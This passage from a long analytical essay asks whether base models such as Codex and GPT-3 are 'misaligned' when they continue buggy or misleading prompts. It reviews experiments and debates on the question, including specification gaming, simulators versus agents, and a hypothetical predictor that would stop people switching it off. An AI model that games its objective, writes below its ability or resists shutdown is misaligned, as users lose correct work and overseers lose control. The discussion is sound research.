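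The first route is also underspecified. "Far less data than pretraining" could still be a lot, and the definition doesn't distinguish training that reveals an ability from training that supplies it. Prompts raise a similar worry. Three correct solutions show a model that its output should be correct, but they also show the format, style and usual level of difficulty, which would help a human newcomer too. A stricter rule would count a prompt as evidence of latent capability only if it wouldn't help a competent person do the task. Under that rule, comparing correct examples with no examples gives weak evidence, while comparing correct examples with buggy ones gives stronger evidence because both show the same format.

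The definition also doesn't say how often a model must succeed to count as capable. Chen and colleagues illustrate HumanEval with three problems that the largest Codex solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. It can solve the third in the sense that about one sample in 200 works. Given 100 attempts at each problem, this model solved 72.3 percent of them at least once, compared with 28.8 percent in a single attempt. It would be odd to call it misaligned on all the problems it solved only with more attempts, because identifying the correct sample required tests that the model did not have. The experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing rates, showing that Codex was capable of a lower rate of bugs than it produced.

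### Confusion or continuation

Chen and colleagues thought the most important alternative explanation was that the buggy examples might have been so unlike Codex's training data that they made the model perform worse. The worse code would then be a robustness failure. Codex would have been unable to write good code after such a prompt, so condition (a) would not be met.

They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had designed the bugs to resemble common mistakes, such as off-by-one errors and single-character slips. The bugs were meant to leave code that compiles and often runs without errors but gives a wrong answer.

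This is a good answer for most of the bugs, but it isn't complete. At least one example, as printed in the paper, is not subtle. A function that should return a list of prime numbers ends with a line of invalid Python, which has an "if" without the required "else". Also, even if each bug is of a common type, a file with three polished docstrings in a row, each followed by code that doesn't do what the docstring says, may be rare on GitHub.

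The experiment also doesn't rule out a robustness failure. Codex wrote better code when the prompt contained correct examples, but that doesn't show it could have done better on the same prompts where it did badly. Looking at the errors would also help. A robustness failure should produce errors of all sorts, while a model that is continuing the pattern should make errors that resemble the ones in the prompt. Chen and colleagues reported only whether the code passed.

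*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) supplies both kinds of evidence for a different task. The researchers gave GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, up to 40 examples of a classification task with consistently swapped labels. Accuracy fell, and for most datasets it fell further with more examples. On tasks with more than two labels, the share of GPT-J's answers that followed the swapped labelling rose steadily and had doubled after 40 examples, rather than the answers scattering across the labels.

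A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the experimenters then turned the states of intermediate layers into predictions without running the rest. When the examples had wrong labels, these early predictions were more accurate than the final ones. So the network had the information for a better answer while processing the same misleading prompt, and its later layers moved it towards the false pattern. This is close to what condition (a) requires.

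Condition (b) is harder to satisfy here than in the Codex experiment. Someone who swaps every label consistently may be making a mistake or introducing a new convention that they want the model to follow, and the prompt gives no way to tell which.

Reasoning models also make errors that resemble the ones in their prompts. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on the Game of 24, where the goal is to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They represented each attempt as a tree of operations and measured how similar two attempts were by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The models' attempts were more similar to a failed attempt when they had read it first than when they hadn't.

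Experiments on code support the same conclusion, though none of them separates the explanations as well. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, found that Codex adjusted its output towards anchors in the prompt, as people do after seeing an irrelevant number. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, report that a single potential bug cut the pass rate of one code model, CodeGen-2B-mono, by more than half. But the model had to detect and work around the potential bug in the unfinished program it was given, so some of the drop must come from the task being harder.

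Chen and colleagues had also predicted flaws after ordinary prompts, and *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. The researchers used nearly 17,000 one-line bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with its later fix. They gave code models the lines before each bug and compared the output with the buggy and fixed versions. The models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix.

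They also searched the training data. Neither version appeared for about 67 percent of the pairs, and where only one version appeared, it was more often the fix. The models' preference for the rarer, buggy version could still reflect distribution matching, because every pair comes from a place where a programmer wrote the bug first. An accurate predictor of programmers should predict a bug in many of those places, even if the particular line was not in its training data.

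### Models trained to follow instructions

Instruction tuning doesn't seem to stop errors in the prompt from leading to more errors, though one might expect it to if the errors arise because the model is continuing a document. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that had all been trained further after pretraining, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier reply. The three commercial models' performance dropped by 38 percent on geometry problems and by 40 percent on coding problems. The test sets were small (43 and 50 problems), and the coding set contained only problems the model had already failed once, so the figures should not be read as typical of everyday use.

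Two of their other findings complicate the idea that the model infers a careless author. In multiple-choice tests, the wrong answers were picked at random, so they weren't necessarily mistakes the model found tempting, but they still hurt its performance. And when the researchers supplied one correct solution to a coding problem that had several, the models tended to repeat it and explored fewer alternatives. Inference about the author might explain some of this, but a general tendency to follow whatever is already in the conversation would explain it more simply.

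Instruction tuning may change which parts of a conversation influence a model most. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) compares four open models with their base versions. The tuned models were highly susceptible to false information from the user. Sources of misinformation ranked differently in their influence on the base versions, and the experimenters conclude that instruction tuning is directly responsible for the tuned models' susceptibility to users. This may be because training a model to do what users want also makes it more likely to accept what they say.

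In the Codex experiment, a direct instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Cheng and colleagues found much the same in reasoning models five years later. They told the models that the draft in the prompt was wrong and warned against copying it. On most of the tests, accuracy was still well below its level without a draft. When they looked only at cases where a model had checked the draft and correctly declared it wrong, some models, such as those in Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron family, recovered part of the loss and sometimes did better than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, still did much worse than with no draft.

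By the 2021 definition, GPT-OSS-20B looks misaligned in these cases, and the evidence is stronger than it was for Codex. The model can solve the problem, since it often does so without the draft. It has written that the draft is wrong, and the user has asked for a correct answer. Yet few people would say it chose not to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues compare the effect to anchoring bias, in which people are still influenced by a number after learning that it is worthless. A person influenced this way would also meet the definition, but we would call them distracted. The definition's conditions can't separate a system that isn't trying from one that is trying but is misled by its context. For Codex, the evidence that it wasn't trying to help comes mostly from what we know about its training, and the experiment adds less than the definition suggests.

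Another result from Nam and colleagues makes it plausible that the models could have done better on the same prompts. They used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and added invented mistakes to the training conversations. When errors were present, the resulting models did 43 to 60 percent better than models trained the same way without the invented mistakes. The result leaves open whether such training uncovers an existing ability or builds a new one.

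### Growth with scale

Chen and colleagues inferred from the trend in their results that the misalignment would probably persist, and might get worse, with more data, more parameters and longer training. It has persisted, but the evidence on whether it has grown is mixed.

The clearest support comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named a word at each turn and asked for the running total. They wrote the earlier turns themselves to control what fraction of the previous answers were wrong. They scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its last total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later answers count as wrong.

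When the history contained no mistakes, the largest models were almost perfect at the hundredth turn. As the share of mistakes in the history rose, accuracy fell steadily, and the effect was stronger in larger models. It appeared even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Sinha and colleagues' explanation, which fits the theory of prediction, is that a larger model is better at working out the most likely continuation of its context, and that after a run of mistakes the most likely continuation is another mistake.

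Other comparisons across model sizes gave different results. Al-Kaswan and colleagues included the code model StarCoder2 at 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, and found that the preference for bugs was consistent across the models they tested. Cheng and colleagues tested smaller and larger members of three families of reasoning models. The table gives their results on a set of 132 difficult science questions, with and without one wrong draft in the prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

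| Model | Accuracy without a draft | With one wrong draft | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6% | 35.3% | 16.3 | 32% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 17.4 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 27.1% | 20.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.4 | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 30.1 | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 22.5 | 39% |

In two of the three families the larger model lost more percentage points, as Codex did. In all three it lost a smaller share of its accuracy. Someone who wanted to report that the gap grows with scale and someone who wanted to report that it shrinks could both use this table, which is why it matters that the 2021 result doesn't come with a proportion. The strongest models in the study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost at most about 6 points on competition mathematics with one wrong draft, and on some sets they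 lost nothing. (Gemini 3 Pro was close to a perfect score to begin with, and the sets had between 10 and 21 problems.)

Reasoning mattered more than model size in the running-total task. Versions of Qwen3 that write out their thinking before they answer were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than continue the text. They also found that the models' written reasoning never referred to the earlier answers.

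That second observation may explain why Cheng and colleagues found reasoning models so vulnerable. A model can keep a running total without rereading its old answers closely. But the prompts in Cheng's study contained a full attempt at the problem the model had to solve and an instruction to check it, so the model could not avoid reading the mistake.

None of these experiments tests the 2021 prediction as Chen and colleagues made it. Chen and colleagues extrapolated from models trained only to predict text, whereas the large models in the later studies have also had instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or both. A fair test would run several sizes of base model from one family on the original prompts at a temperature of 1, and report the loss of correct answers as a proportion as well as in percentage points.

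## The objection that a faithful predictor does what it is meant to do

The simplest defence of Codex is that it did its job. Researchers gave it code with bugs in it and it carried on in the same way, as a good predictor of GitHub should. In steps, the argument is:

1. A system is misaligned only if it departs from what it is for.
2. A base model is for predicting text.
3. Base models predict text well.
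4. So a base model is not misaligned when it gives a user bad text that was the likely continuation.

The claim that base models predict well is fairly safe when a model continues buggy code with more bugs, but much less safe when it makes up someone's birthday. Most of the disagreement is about what a base model is for, which could mean what its training rewarded, what its maker wanted, or what the person using it wants.

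### The 2021 exchange

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized the Codex paper in his Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He praised the experiment because he thought it captured something people expect of dangerous AI systems. A commenter named Adam disagreed. He thought GPT-3 and Codex worked more like simulators of whatever processes produce text than like agents. For a model of that kind, he wrote, "this is not misalignment, this is intended behavior", because it was trained to find the most probable continuation, not to work out what a user meant. He added that people who were good at getting what they wanted from GPT-3 had learned to treat it as a "prompt continuation engine".

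The remark about skilled users is true but proves little, because people learn to work around faults as well as to use features. For example, a driver can learn to stop an old car with faulty brakes by pumping the pedal.

Shah answered that he cared whether the model solved his problem, not what it was trained for. He then asked whether Adam would also refuse to count the standard examples of reward misspecification as misalignment, since the agents in them maximize exactly the reward they were given. Those agents had not learned to work out what their designers meant either.

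### The comparison with specification gaming

Suppose a company trains a robot vacuum cleaner by rewarding it for every gram of dust it picks up, and the robot learns to empty its bag on the carpet and start again. This is specification gaming, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. If a system's purpose is whatever its training rewards, the robot is fulfilling its purpose.

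Few alignment researchers would accept this objection. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract, in which a goal has to be turned into terms that another party can act on. The paper counts an AI as misaligned whenever the reward function it uses to choose its behaviour differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Similarly, an employee who exploits a badly drafted bonus scheme causes a problem for the employer even while keeping to the contract.

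Adam agreed that the known examples of specification gaming were misalignment, but he still felt that Codex was different. One could defend that feeling by saying that a system's purpose might be whatever its maker wanted from it, and training might be only a means to that. On this view, the robot is misaligned because its maker wanted clean floors, but a base model is not misaligned if its maker wanted a text predictor.

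For researchers who want to predict GitHub, a model that predicts more bugs after bugs isn't gaming its specification. It achieved a low loss in the way they hoped, so the bugs show that the training worked. The robot's case is different, because when its designers see dust on the carpet, they realize that the reward doesn't measure what they intended, and they change it.

This seems to be the best version of the objection, but it depends on what the makers of a particular model wanted, and the evidence about Codex counts against it. Chen and colleagues judged their models by whether the code passed tests, reasoning that programmers judge code that way. They also measured how well the models predicted unseen code from GitHub, but in their conclusion they say they investigated whether language models could learn to write functionally correct code. They recommended choosing the sampling temperature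 that gave the best pass rate (0.2 for a single attempt with a 679-million-parameter model), even though a low temperature distorts a model's predictions.

OpenAI wanted working code, and used prediction as a way to get it. It trained a variant of Codex, called Codex-S, on correctly implemented standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7 percent of the HumanEval problems in one attempt, compared with 28.8 percent for Codex. Someone who only wanted a faithful predictor of GitHub would have had no reason to select the correct functions. A separate production version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a product that suggests code to programmers.

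GPT-3 is a less clear case, because researchers were interested, for its own sake, in how well a large model could predict text. But OpenAI was also selling access to GPT-3, and one reason Ouyang and colleagues gave for fixing its behaviour was that companies were using language models in hundreds of applications. By then, predicting text was at most one of GPT-3's purposes.

### Whether predictable behaviour can be misaligned

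Adam also suggested that the word seemed wrong to him because Codex's behaviour was so obvious. Most examples of specification gaming exploit a bug or a loophole that he would expect a person to miss, even with access to the exact loss and the training environment. But anyone who hears that Codex predicts the most probable next token, given all the code it has seen, would expect it to follow buggy code with buggy code.

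Shah replied that whether a failure is obvious shouldn't decide whether it counts as misalignment. A superintelligent system that cared only about making paperclips would obviously be bad, and everyone would still call it misaligned. He thought people chose subtle examples of specification gaming to show how hard it is to avoid, not because only subtle cases count. Adam said Shah was probably right.

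The word "misaligned" can probably apply to behaviour that people expect, just as a bridge that everyone expects to collapse is still unsafe. It's also unclear how many people would have expected Codex's behaviour. Adam's test was what someone would predict after an explanation of how Codex works, and many programmers who accepted its suggestions probably never had one.

Because Chen and colleagues had deduced the result from the training objective before they reported it, the experiment was a useful check on their reasoning but gave less reason to worry about unknown failures than a surprise would have. Predictability also affects responsibility, since a company that knows its model copies bugs and sells it without a warning has less excuse than one that had no way of knowing.

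### Whether the critic conceded too much

The person who wrote most of the Codex paper's appendix on alignment then joined the discussion and asked whether Adam had the same complaint about its language. Adam read the appendix and said he was fine with it. It put words like "chooses" in scare quotes and made clear what they stood for. He also said that Shah had persuaded him that "misalignment is the right term".

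It isn't clear how much of his original position he had to give up. Earlier in the thread he had explained that by "misalignment" he meant "inner misalignment". Inner misalignment is when the objective is good but the trained system's behaviour doesn't match it, while outer misalignment is when the objective itself is wrong. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) explains this distinction. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dust is an outer failure. An inner failure would be a robot whose reward did measure clean floors, but which had learned to avoid the rooms where its training had gone badly.

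When Codex continues bugs with bugs, its behaviour matches its training objective. That isn't inner misalignment, so Adam's first comment was correct in the sense he had in mind. Shah's replies don't contradict it, because they show that the objective was wrong for a programmer who wants working code, which is outer misalignment. Adam could have said that Codex was misaligned only in the outer sense. That would have been more informative than accepting the term without qualification, particularly for readers who associate misalignment with a system that has picked up aims of its own.

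He also didn't question Shah's phrase "my problem." Shah was speaking as a user who wants help with code, but other people use the same model for other things, and some would be annoyed if it behaved as Shah wanted.

### Four cases

A weather forecaster who predicts a storm is not misaligned with people who were hoping for sun. They would rather have good weather, but they want the forecaster to be accurate. People who judge the forecaster by what forecasters are for will agree here with people who judge the forecaster by whether their problem gets solved, because a forecaster's job is to provide what the public needs from a forecast.

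The comparison makes base models look better than it should, though, because a forecast doesn't cause the weather. A base model is forecasting when it assigns probabilities to continuations, but software then draws a continuation from those probabilities and inserts it in someone's program. If a forecaster were connected to a rain machine so that, for example, a forecast of a 60 percent chance of rain caused rain 60 percent of the time, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but the machine would still produce rain that people didn't want. It would be odd to blame the forecaster for this rather than the person who connected the machine.

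Suppose two people use the same base model. A novelist gives it ten pages of a diary whose narrator can't spell and keeps getting history wrong, and she wants an eleventh page with the same kinds of mistakes. A programmer gives it a file with three buggy functions and wants a fourth that works. In both cases the model continues the document as it began, so the novelist gets what she wanted but the programmer gets another buggy function. The weights are identical, so if misalignment were a property of the weights alone, it would be present in both cases or in neither.

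In the ideal that Chen and colleagues describe, a fully aligned code model would "always write the best code it was capable of" and would also follow the user's instructions. These two requirements conflict when a teacher asks for a program with a bug in it as an exercise for students.

One could reply on Shah's behalf that the novelist was lucky. If she had wanted the narrator's spelling corrected from page eleven onwards, the model would probably have produced the same sort of page. Its output suited her purpose but did not depend on it. A model that worked out what each person wanted and acted on that would satisfy the novelist, the programmer and the teacher. It would be aligned with its users in a way that a base model is not, even with the people it happens to please.

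This is a good reply, and it explains why the 2021 definition includes whether a model can tell what its user wants. But it sets a standard that we don't apply to tools. Carpenters don't fault a hammer for failing to adjust to their wishes, though people do expect an assistant to find out what they want. Whether a base model should meet that standard depends on whether someone has offered it as an assistant.

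Suppose a company puts a chat window in front of a base model and advertises it as a helpful assistant. A parent asks for an explanation of the moon landing and gets four more requests instead of an explanation. The company can hardly defend this by saying that the model is for predicting text, because it told its customers something else. Now suppose the company had called the product a text continuation tool and told customers to type the beginning of the document they wanted. If the parent typed the same prompt and got the same four requests, we'd be inclined to say that the parent had misunderstood the product. The model and its output are the same in both cases, which differ only in what the company led people to expect.

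Finally, a laboratory might train a base model to study how the loss falls as the amount of data grows, and never let anyone generate text with it. The only purpose involved is the laboratory's, and the model serves it. The 2021 definition refers to what "the user would prefer", but this model has no user. The phrase could perhaps mean an imaginary user, but we would have no basis for choosing between a novelist and a programmer.

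However, a model isn't excused just because it is for research. Chen and colleagues note, in discussing bias, that the Codex models they tested were built for research. That research was about writing correct code, and a model can fall short of that purpose without ever reaching a customer. Research can also aim to imitate people. For example, when the developers set the chess model Maia-2 to a low rating, they often want it to blunder.

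### Misalignment as a relation

The cases suggest that a system is misaligned only relative to some party's purpose. If so, the claim "GPT-3 is misaligned" is incomplete until we specify whose purpose we mean. It might be true for the parent who asked about the moon and false for a researcher measuring loss.

Several existing definitions depend on what people want or intend, but they differ in whether they specify which people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares three of them. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective", without saying which human. Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with the system's objectives. Leonard Dung calls a model aligned if its goals, values or objective function correspond to those that its designers want it to have. If the designers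 of a base model wanted a predictor, the model is aligned by Dung's definition, whatever its users think. The answer under Carlsmith's definition depends on whose intentions count.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the party an explicit part of the problem by borrowing the principal-agent model from economics, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal. It describes misalignment along three axes: objectives, information and principals. All three appear in the Codex experiment. Next-token prediction was a proxy for the objective of writing working code. The imagined user hadn't noticed the bugs, but they affected the model's predictions. A different principal, such as the teacher with the debugging exercise, might have been content with the result.

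Philosophers have long debated a similar question about function. On an etiological account, a thing's function comes from its history. For example, activity in a frog's brain has the function of carrying information about flies if carrying that information helped the frog's ancestors survive and reproduce. On this account, a neural network gets its function from training, so a base model's function is to predict text.

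*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues instead that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict the next token. On this account, the premise that a base model is for predicting text is false, or at least incomplete, whenever a company deploys the model to do something else.

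The account was built for a different problem, deciding what the internal states of AI models represent. Part of the case for it is that researchers who study those states usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people now use it for, and care less about the role that training gave each part. That reason also applies to whether GPT-3's list of requests was a failure, but not to why GPT-3 produced the list, since the answer to that lies in its training. Adam's remarks about finding the most probable continuation explain the output well, but Shah was evaluating it. Some of their disagreement seems to come from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

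### Resistance from the philosophy of malfunction

Philosophical work on ordinary software supports the objection. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) consider a program that was supposed to multiply two numbers but adds them because of a slip in the code. They attribute the mistake to the programmer and deny that the program malfunctions, since every copy computes a sum, as the code specifies, and no copy is less reliable than the others. They argue that a copy of a program always satisfies its design, although the design itself can be flawed.

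Comparing a base model to a program that adds correctly when its user needed to multiply defends the model only by blaming its design, and the user still gets the wrong result. The comparison supports the view that the failure is one of outer alignment, meaning that the objective itself was wrong. It also fits trained networks less well than ordinary programs, because nobody writes a network's weights by hand, and the trained network may not do what the training objective called for. A model that invents a birthday has departed from its objective, and nothing comparable happens in the adding program.

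Floridi and colleagues also discuss products that do their job but have bad side effects. We don't usually call a car faulty for polluting, but an oven that scorches the kitchen floor is faulty even if it cooks well. They argue that the cases differ because a comparable oven could cook without scorching the floor, whereas a petrol engine can't avoid producing exhaust.

The result of this test for a base model depends on the model's function. If its function is to predict web text, the occasional list of requests is like exhaust, since a model that never produced one would be a worse predictor. If its function is to carry out requests, the list is like the scorched floor, at least since InstructGPT showed that a model of the same size could do better. Floridi and colleagues allow that pollution may come to count as a fault once clean cars are available at a similar cost. By the same reasoning,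 GPT-3's lists could have been a limitation in 2020 and a fault in 2022, even though GPT-3 itself hadn't changed. That would be strange if misalignment were something inside the model, but we would expect it if misalignment is a relation between the model and things outside it.

However, they limit how far a user's purpose can go. A telephone that someone uses as a doorstop isn't malfunctioning if it holds the door badly, because neither its designer nor common usage made it a doorstop. A defender of base models could likewise say that GPT-3 is not a bad assistant, because it isn't an assistant.

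The objection seems right for a research model that someone has downloaded out of curiosity. It is much less convincing for GPT-3 in 2022, when customers were building products on it and paying OpenAI for access. Customers are entitled to judge a product by the use it was sold for, even if it was designed for a different one.

### Keeping the word from covering everything

If failing to serve any purpose of any party counts as misalignment, practically every AI system is misaligned with someone. The relational reading therefore needs restrictions. The doorstop example suggests one, which is to count only purposes that the maker, the deployer or common practice has given people reason to rely on.

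The purpose also has to be settled before anyone sees the result, as Großmann (2026) recommends in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He warns that if people work out the intention afterwards, they can describe almost any harmful outcome as unintended, and "misalignment" becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2000. If transformers did great harm decades later, a definition based on consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect, even if it did just what people wanted at the time. He compares this to judging negligence in hindsight.

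The best-known examples of unhelpful base models pass this test. The moon-landing prompt included what the parent wanted, and some of the Codex prompts included explicit instructions to write correct code. By contrast, if a user asks for a poem about autumn and decides only after reading it that it should have rhymed, the missing rhyme is not evidence of misalignment.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, asks whether AI should be aligned with people's instructions, their intentions, their preferences or something broader. If a programmer pastes in a buggy file with no instruction about bugs, a model that adds another bug goes against only the programmer's intention. When Chen and colleagues added the comment asking for correct code, the same behaviour went against both the intention and the instruction. The complaint against Codex is stronger in that condition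 because it depends less on guessing what the user wanted.

A forum comment, *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits “misalignment”, regardless of the cause?*, uses an imaginary incident report about a navigation app to examine this question. The company has just released changes that make the app prefer routes with fewer turns, steer drivers away from predicted congestion more aggressively, and offer fewer alternative routes. The changes interact to cause a 14-mile traffic jam, even though both the company and the drivers wanted the drivers to get home quickly.

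If failing someone's legitimate purpose were enough to make a system misaligned, the app would be misaligned, but most people would say it had a bug. The 2021 definition helps avoid this result by requiring that the system be capable of the better output, and nothing in the story suggests that the app had better routes available and sent drivers elsewhere. Without some such requirement, "misaligned" would mean little more than "disappointing". The relational reading can include this requirement and still cover Codex, the case that started the dispute, because Codex wrote better code when its prompt contained good code.

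### Model, objective or deployment

Once we know whose purpose a system has failed, we can more easily ask where the fault lies. The trained model is at fault if it has departed from a sound objective, as when it gets stuck in a loop that no real document would contain. If it faithfully continues bad text, the possible sources of the fault are the objective, the data and the way someone used the model.

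The remedies that Chen and colleagues propose for Codex suggest that Ouyang and colleagues are only partly right to blame the objective. One remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback, replaces the objective. Another, removing buggy code from the training data, keeps the objective but changes the text the model has to predict. A third is to label the training data by quality and give the model the "high quality" label when people use it.

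In the made-up corpus of careful and careless authors, an ideal predictor that has seen three buggy functions gives the next function a 59 percent chance of having a bug. Suppose every file in the corpus starts with a label that correctly identifies its author as careful or careless, and the deployer puts the "careful" label at the top of the programmer's file. The predicted chance of a bug falls to 10 percent, the rate for careful authors. The model is still a faithful predictor with the same training objective, but it is now much more useful to the programmer.

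The labels would have to be very accurate. Three bugs are such strong evidence of carelessness that if the label were wrong for 5 percent of authors of each kind, the prediction would fall only to 47 percent. If it were wrong for 1 percent, the prediction would be 28 percent. Real labels of code quality would also raise a problem that this example avoids. A file with three obvious bugs would seldom be labeled "high quality" in training, so the model would have few examples of that combination to learn from.

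Still, the example suggests that predicting faithfully and being useful don't always conflict. They conflict when the prompt makes bad text likely, and the people who assemble the data or build the product have some control over that. A deployer can also put worked examples before each request, which narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT but didn't close it.

How one divides the blame may not matter much for GPT-3 and Codex, because OpenAI chose the objective, trained the models and sold access to them. It matters more when different organizations do these things. If one company releases a base model's weights and describes them accurately, and another presents the same model to the public as an assistant, calling the model misaligned doesn't identify which company should have acted differently.

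## Whether the predictor or the character it writes can be misaligned

When a base model continues the diary of a narrator who can't spell, the bad spelling is the narrator's limitation, because the same model can write flawless prose from a different prompt. Aims seem to work the same way. If a base model writes a speech for a villain who plans to poison a city, the villain wants people dead, but it's far from clear that the model wants anything. Some people conclude that a base model has no aims of its own and that we should therefore ask only whether the characters it writes are aligned.

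### Simulators and characters

The usual vocabulary for this view comes from *Simulators* (2022) by Janus, the pseudonym of a researcher then working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains, people who worried about advanced AI in the 2010s argued over designs such as agents, which pursue a goal without further instructions; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions. Janus thought GPT was none of these, although a suitable prompt can make it behave like any of them.

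Janus calls a model trained to predict its data a simulator, and the things it produces simulacra. Simulacra that speak or write can more plainly be called characters. The main analogy is with physics. The same laws of physics govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, and the failure is evidence about the student, not the laws. On this account, GPT is a rule for continuing text, and the characters develop according to that rule. A single page can contain several characters who want opposite things, and any of them can disappear when the scene changes.

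From this, Janus draws the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can produce agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. It rests on the older orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and on the premise that a good enough predictor could in principle predict any agent. If both are true, a better predictor isn't limited to better or cleverer characters. The chess model Maia-2 is a small example, since it plays well or badly depending on the rating it is given.

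Janus also gives reasons why the training text wouldn't give the model a goal. The people who wrote it wanted incompatible things and often acted against their own interests. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, don't advance anybody's goal. And when the next token is uncertain, the model minimizes loss by spreading probability over several options, whereas we would expect an agent with a goal to pick the best one.

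The thesis depends on the assumption, which Janus states in a footnote, that training has produced a model that only predicts. If it has produced something else, the simulator itself could be misaligned with its training objective, whatever its characters are like. *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* therefore discusses inner misalignment separately for the simulator and its characters.

Oliver Habryka, who thinks the central claim of *Simulators* is wrong, objected in a later comment that predicting text can be much harder than imitating the people who wrote it, a point he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky. For example, a web page might list the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, as in "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict what comes next. Habryka expects a good predictor to do a great deal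 of thinking that isn't simulation, much as an actor thinks about many things that the character doesn't.

Shah, the DeepMind researcher from the 2021 exchange, agreed in this discussion that claims about the network's internal workings would be overconfident. He defended the account only as a rough way to predict what a base model will write, by working out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far and then asking what that process would produce next. This method is useful, but it doesn't describe the network, so we can't use it to determine whether something in the network has aims of its own.

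### The predictor as an agent

According to Janus, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer with long experience of GPT-3, said in an online chat that people who spend enough time with GPT come to see it as an agent whose only concern is playing roles. After talking to Gwern, Janus added a note giving a subtler version, in which a model that predicts how the world unfolds may have to learn the same kind of optimizing thought that agents use.

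In reply to the simpler version, Janus argued that an agent that wanted to predict text would have reason to make text easier to predict, to improve itself, and to stop people from switching it off. Pretraining doesn't reward any of this. The model's output never enters the training text, so it can't lower its loss by changing what it has to predict.

In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. Janus describes a generator of anime pictures that always drew people with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator could avoid them by producing poses that hid them. A base model in training can't avoid difficult passages this way, because it must predict whatever text the corpus contains. Janus would be willing to call a text generator trained adversarially an agent that wants to play its role accurately.

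Janus's reply is strong, but it has limits. Training adjusts the network's computation at each position partly to help with predictions at later positions, as Janus concedes, though that doesn't reward the network for altering the text. A more serious limit is that the reply only addresses what training rewards, and a network might end up with aims that training didn't reward.

*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* compares simulators with active inference, a theory of the brain in which an organism reduces its prediction errors both by revising its beliefs and by acting on the world. The essay argues that if training changes so that a model's outputs feed back more tightly into what it later has to predict, its predictions could begin to change the world to match them, without the model becoming a classical agent.

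The behaviour of the models of 2021 could hardly show whether they were agents that wanted only to predict well or simulators that wanted nothing, because both would continue the bugs in a prompt. The Codex experiment does count against a third description, a system determined to write good code, since such a system should ignore the bugs. In the discussion under the Alignment Newsletter, Shah doubted that he and Gwern would differ much in what they expected GPT-3 to do. Adam, the critic of the Codex paper, agreed but thought the difference would matter in larger models. If Gwern was right about those, Adam argued, we would have a single agent that we probably shouldn't trust. Otherwise, the models would still have no motivation, and researchers could perhaps use them to help with alignment. Shah replied that nobody knew which situation we would be in.

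The question still seems unsettled. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* cites an early 2024 estimate of a 5 to 10 percent chance that scaling up pretrained models alone would lead to a catastrophic problem. It treats reinforcement learning that accidentally selects for misaligned models as a separate danger.

### Whether it is safer to have no motivation

Adam thought a model's lack of motivation might be a good property. In a comment on the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that such a model "also doesn't have a motivation to do all the things we don't want". He thought this made the model somewhat corrigible by default, meaning that people could correct it without resistance, because they could change its motivation by changing the prompt.

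For Shah, the goal of alignment is a model motivated to help us, so a model with no motivation is misaligned even though it isn't trying to do anything else. He wrote that if a system is capable enough to threaten humanity's survival and has no motivation, we should want to give it one. He called this his best guess and said he didn't hold it with high confidence.

Janus comes close to Adam's position but is careful about the word "corrigible". In Paul Christiano's sense, a corrigible system is willing for people to turn it off or change its goal, whereas GPT is indifferent to both. The prompt specifies much of the character, and training gives the model no incentive to control the prompt. Janus notes that a character that understood its situation might have such an incentive.

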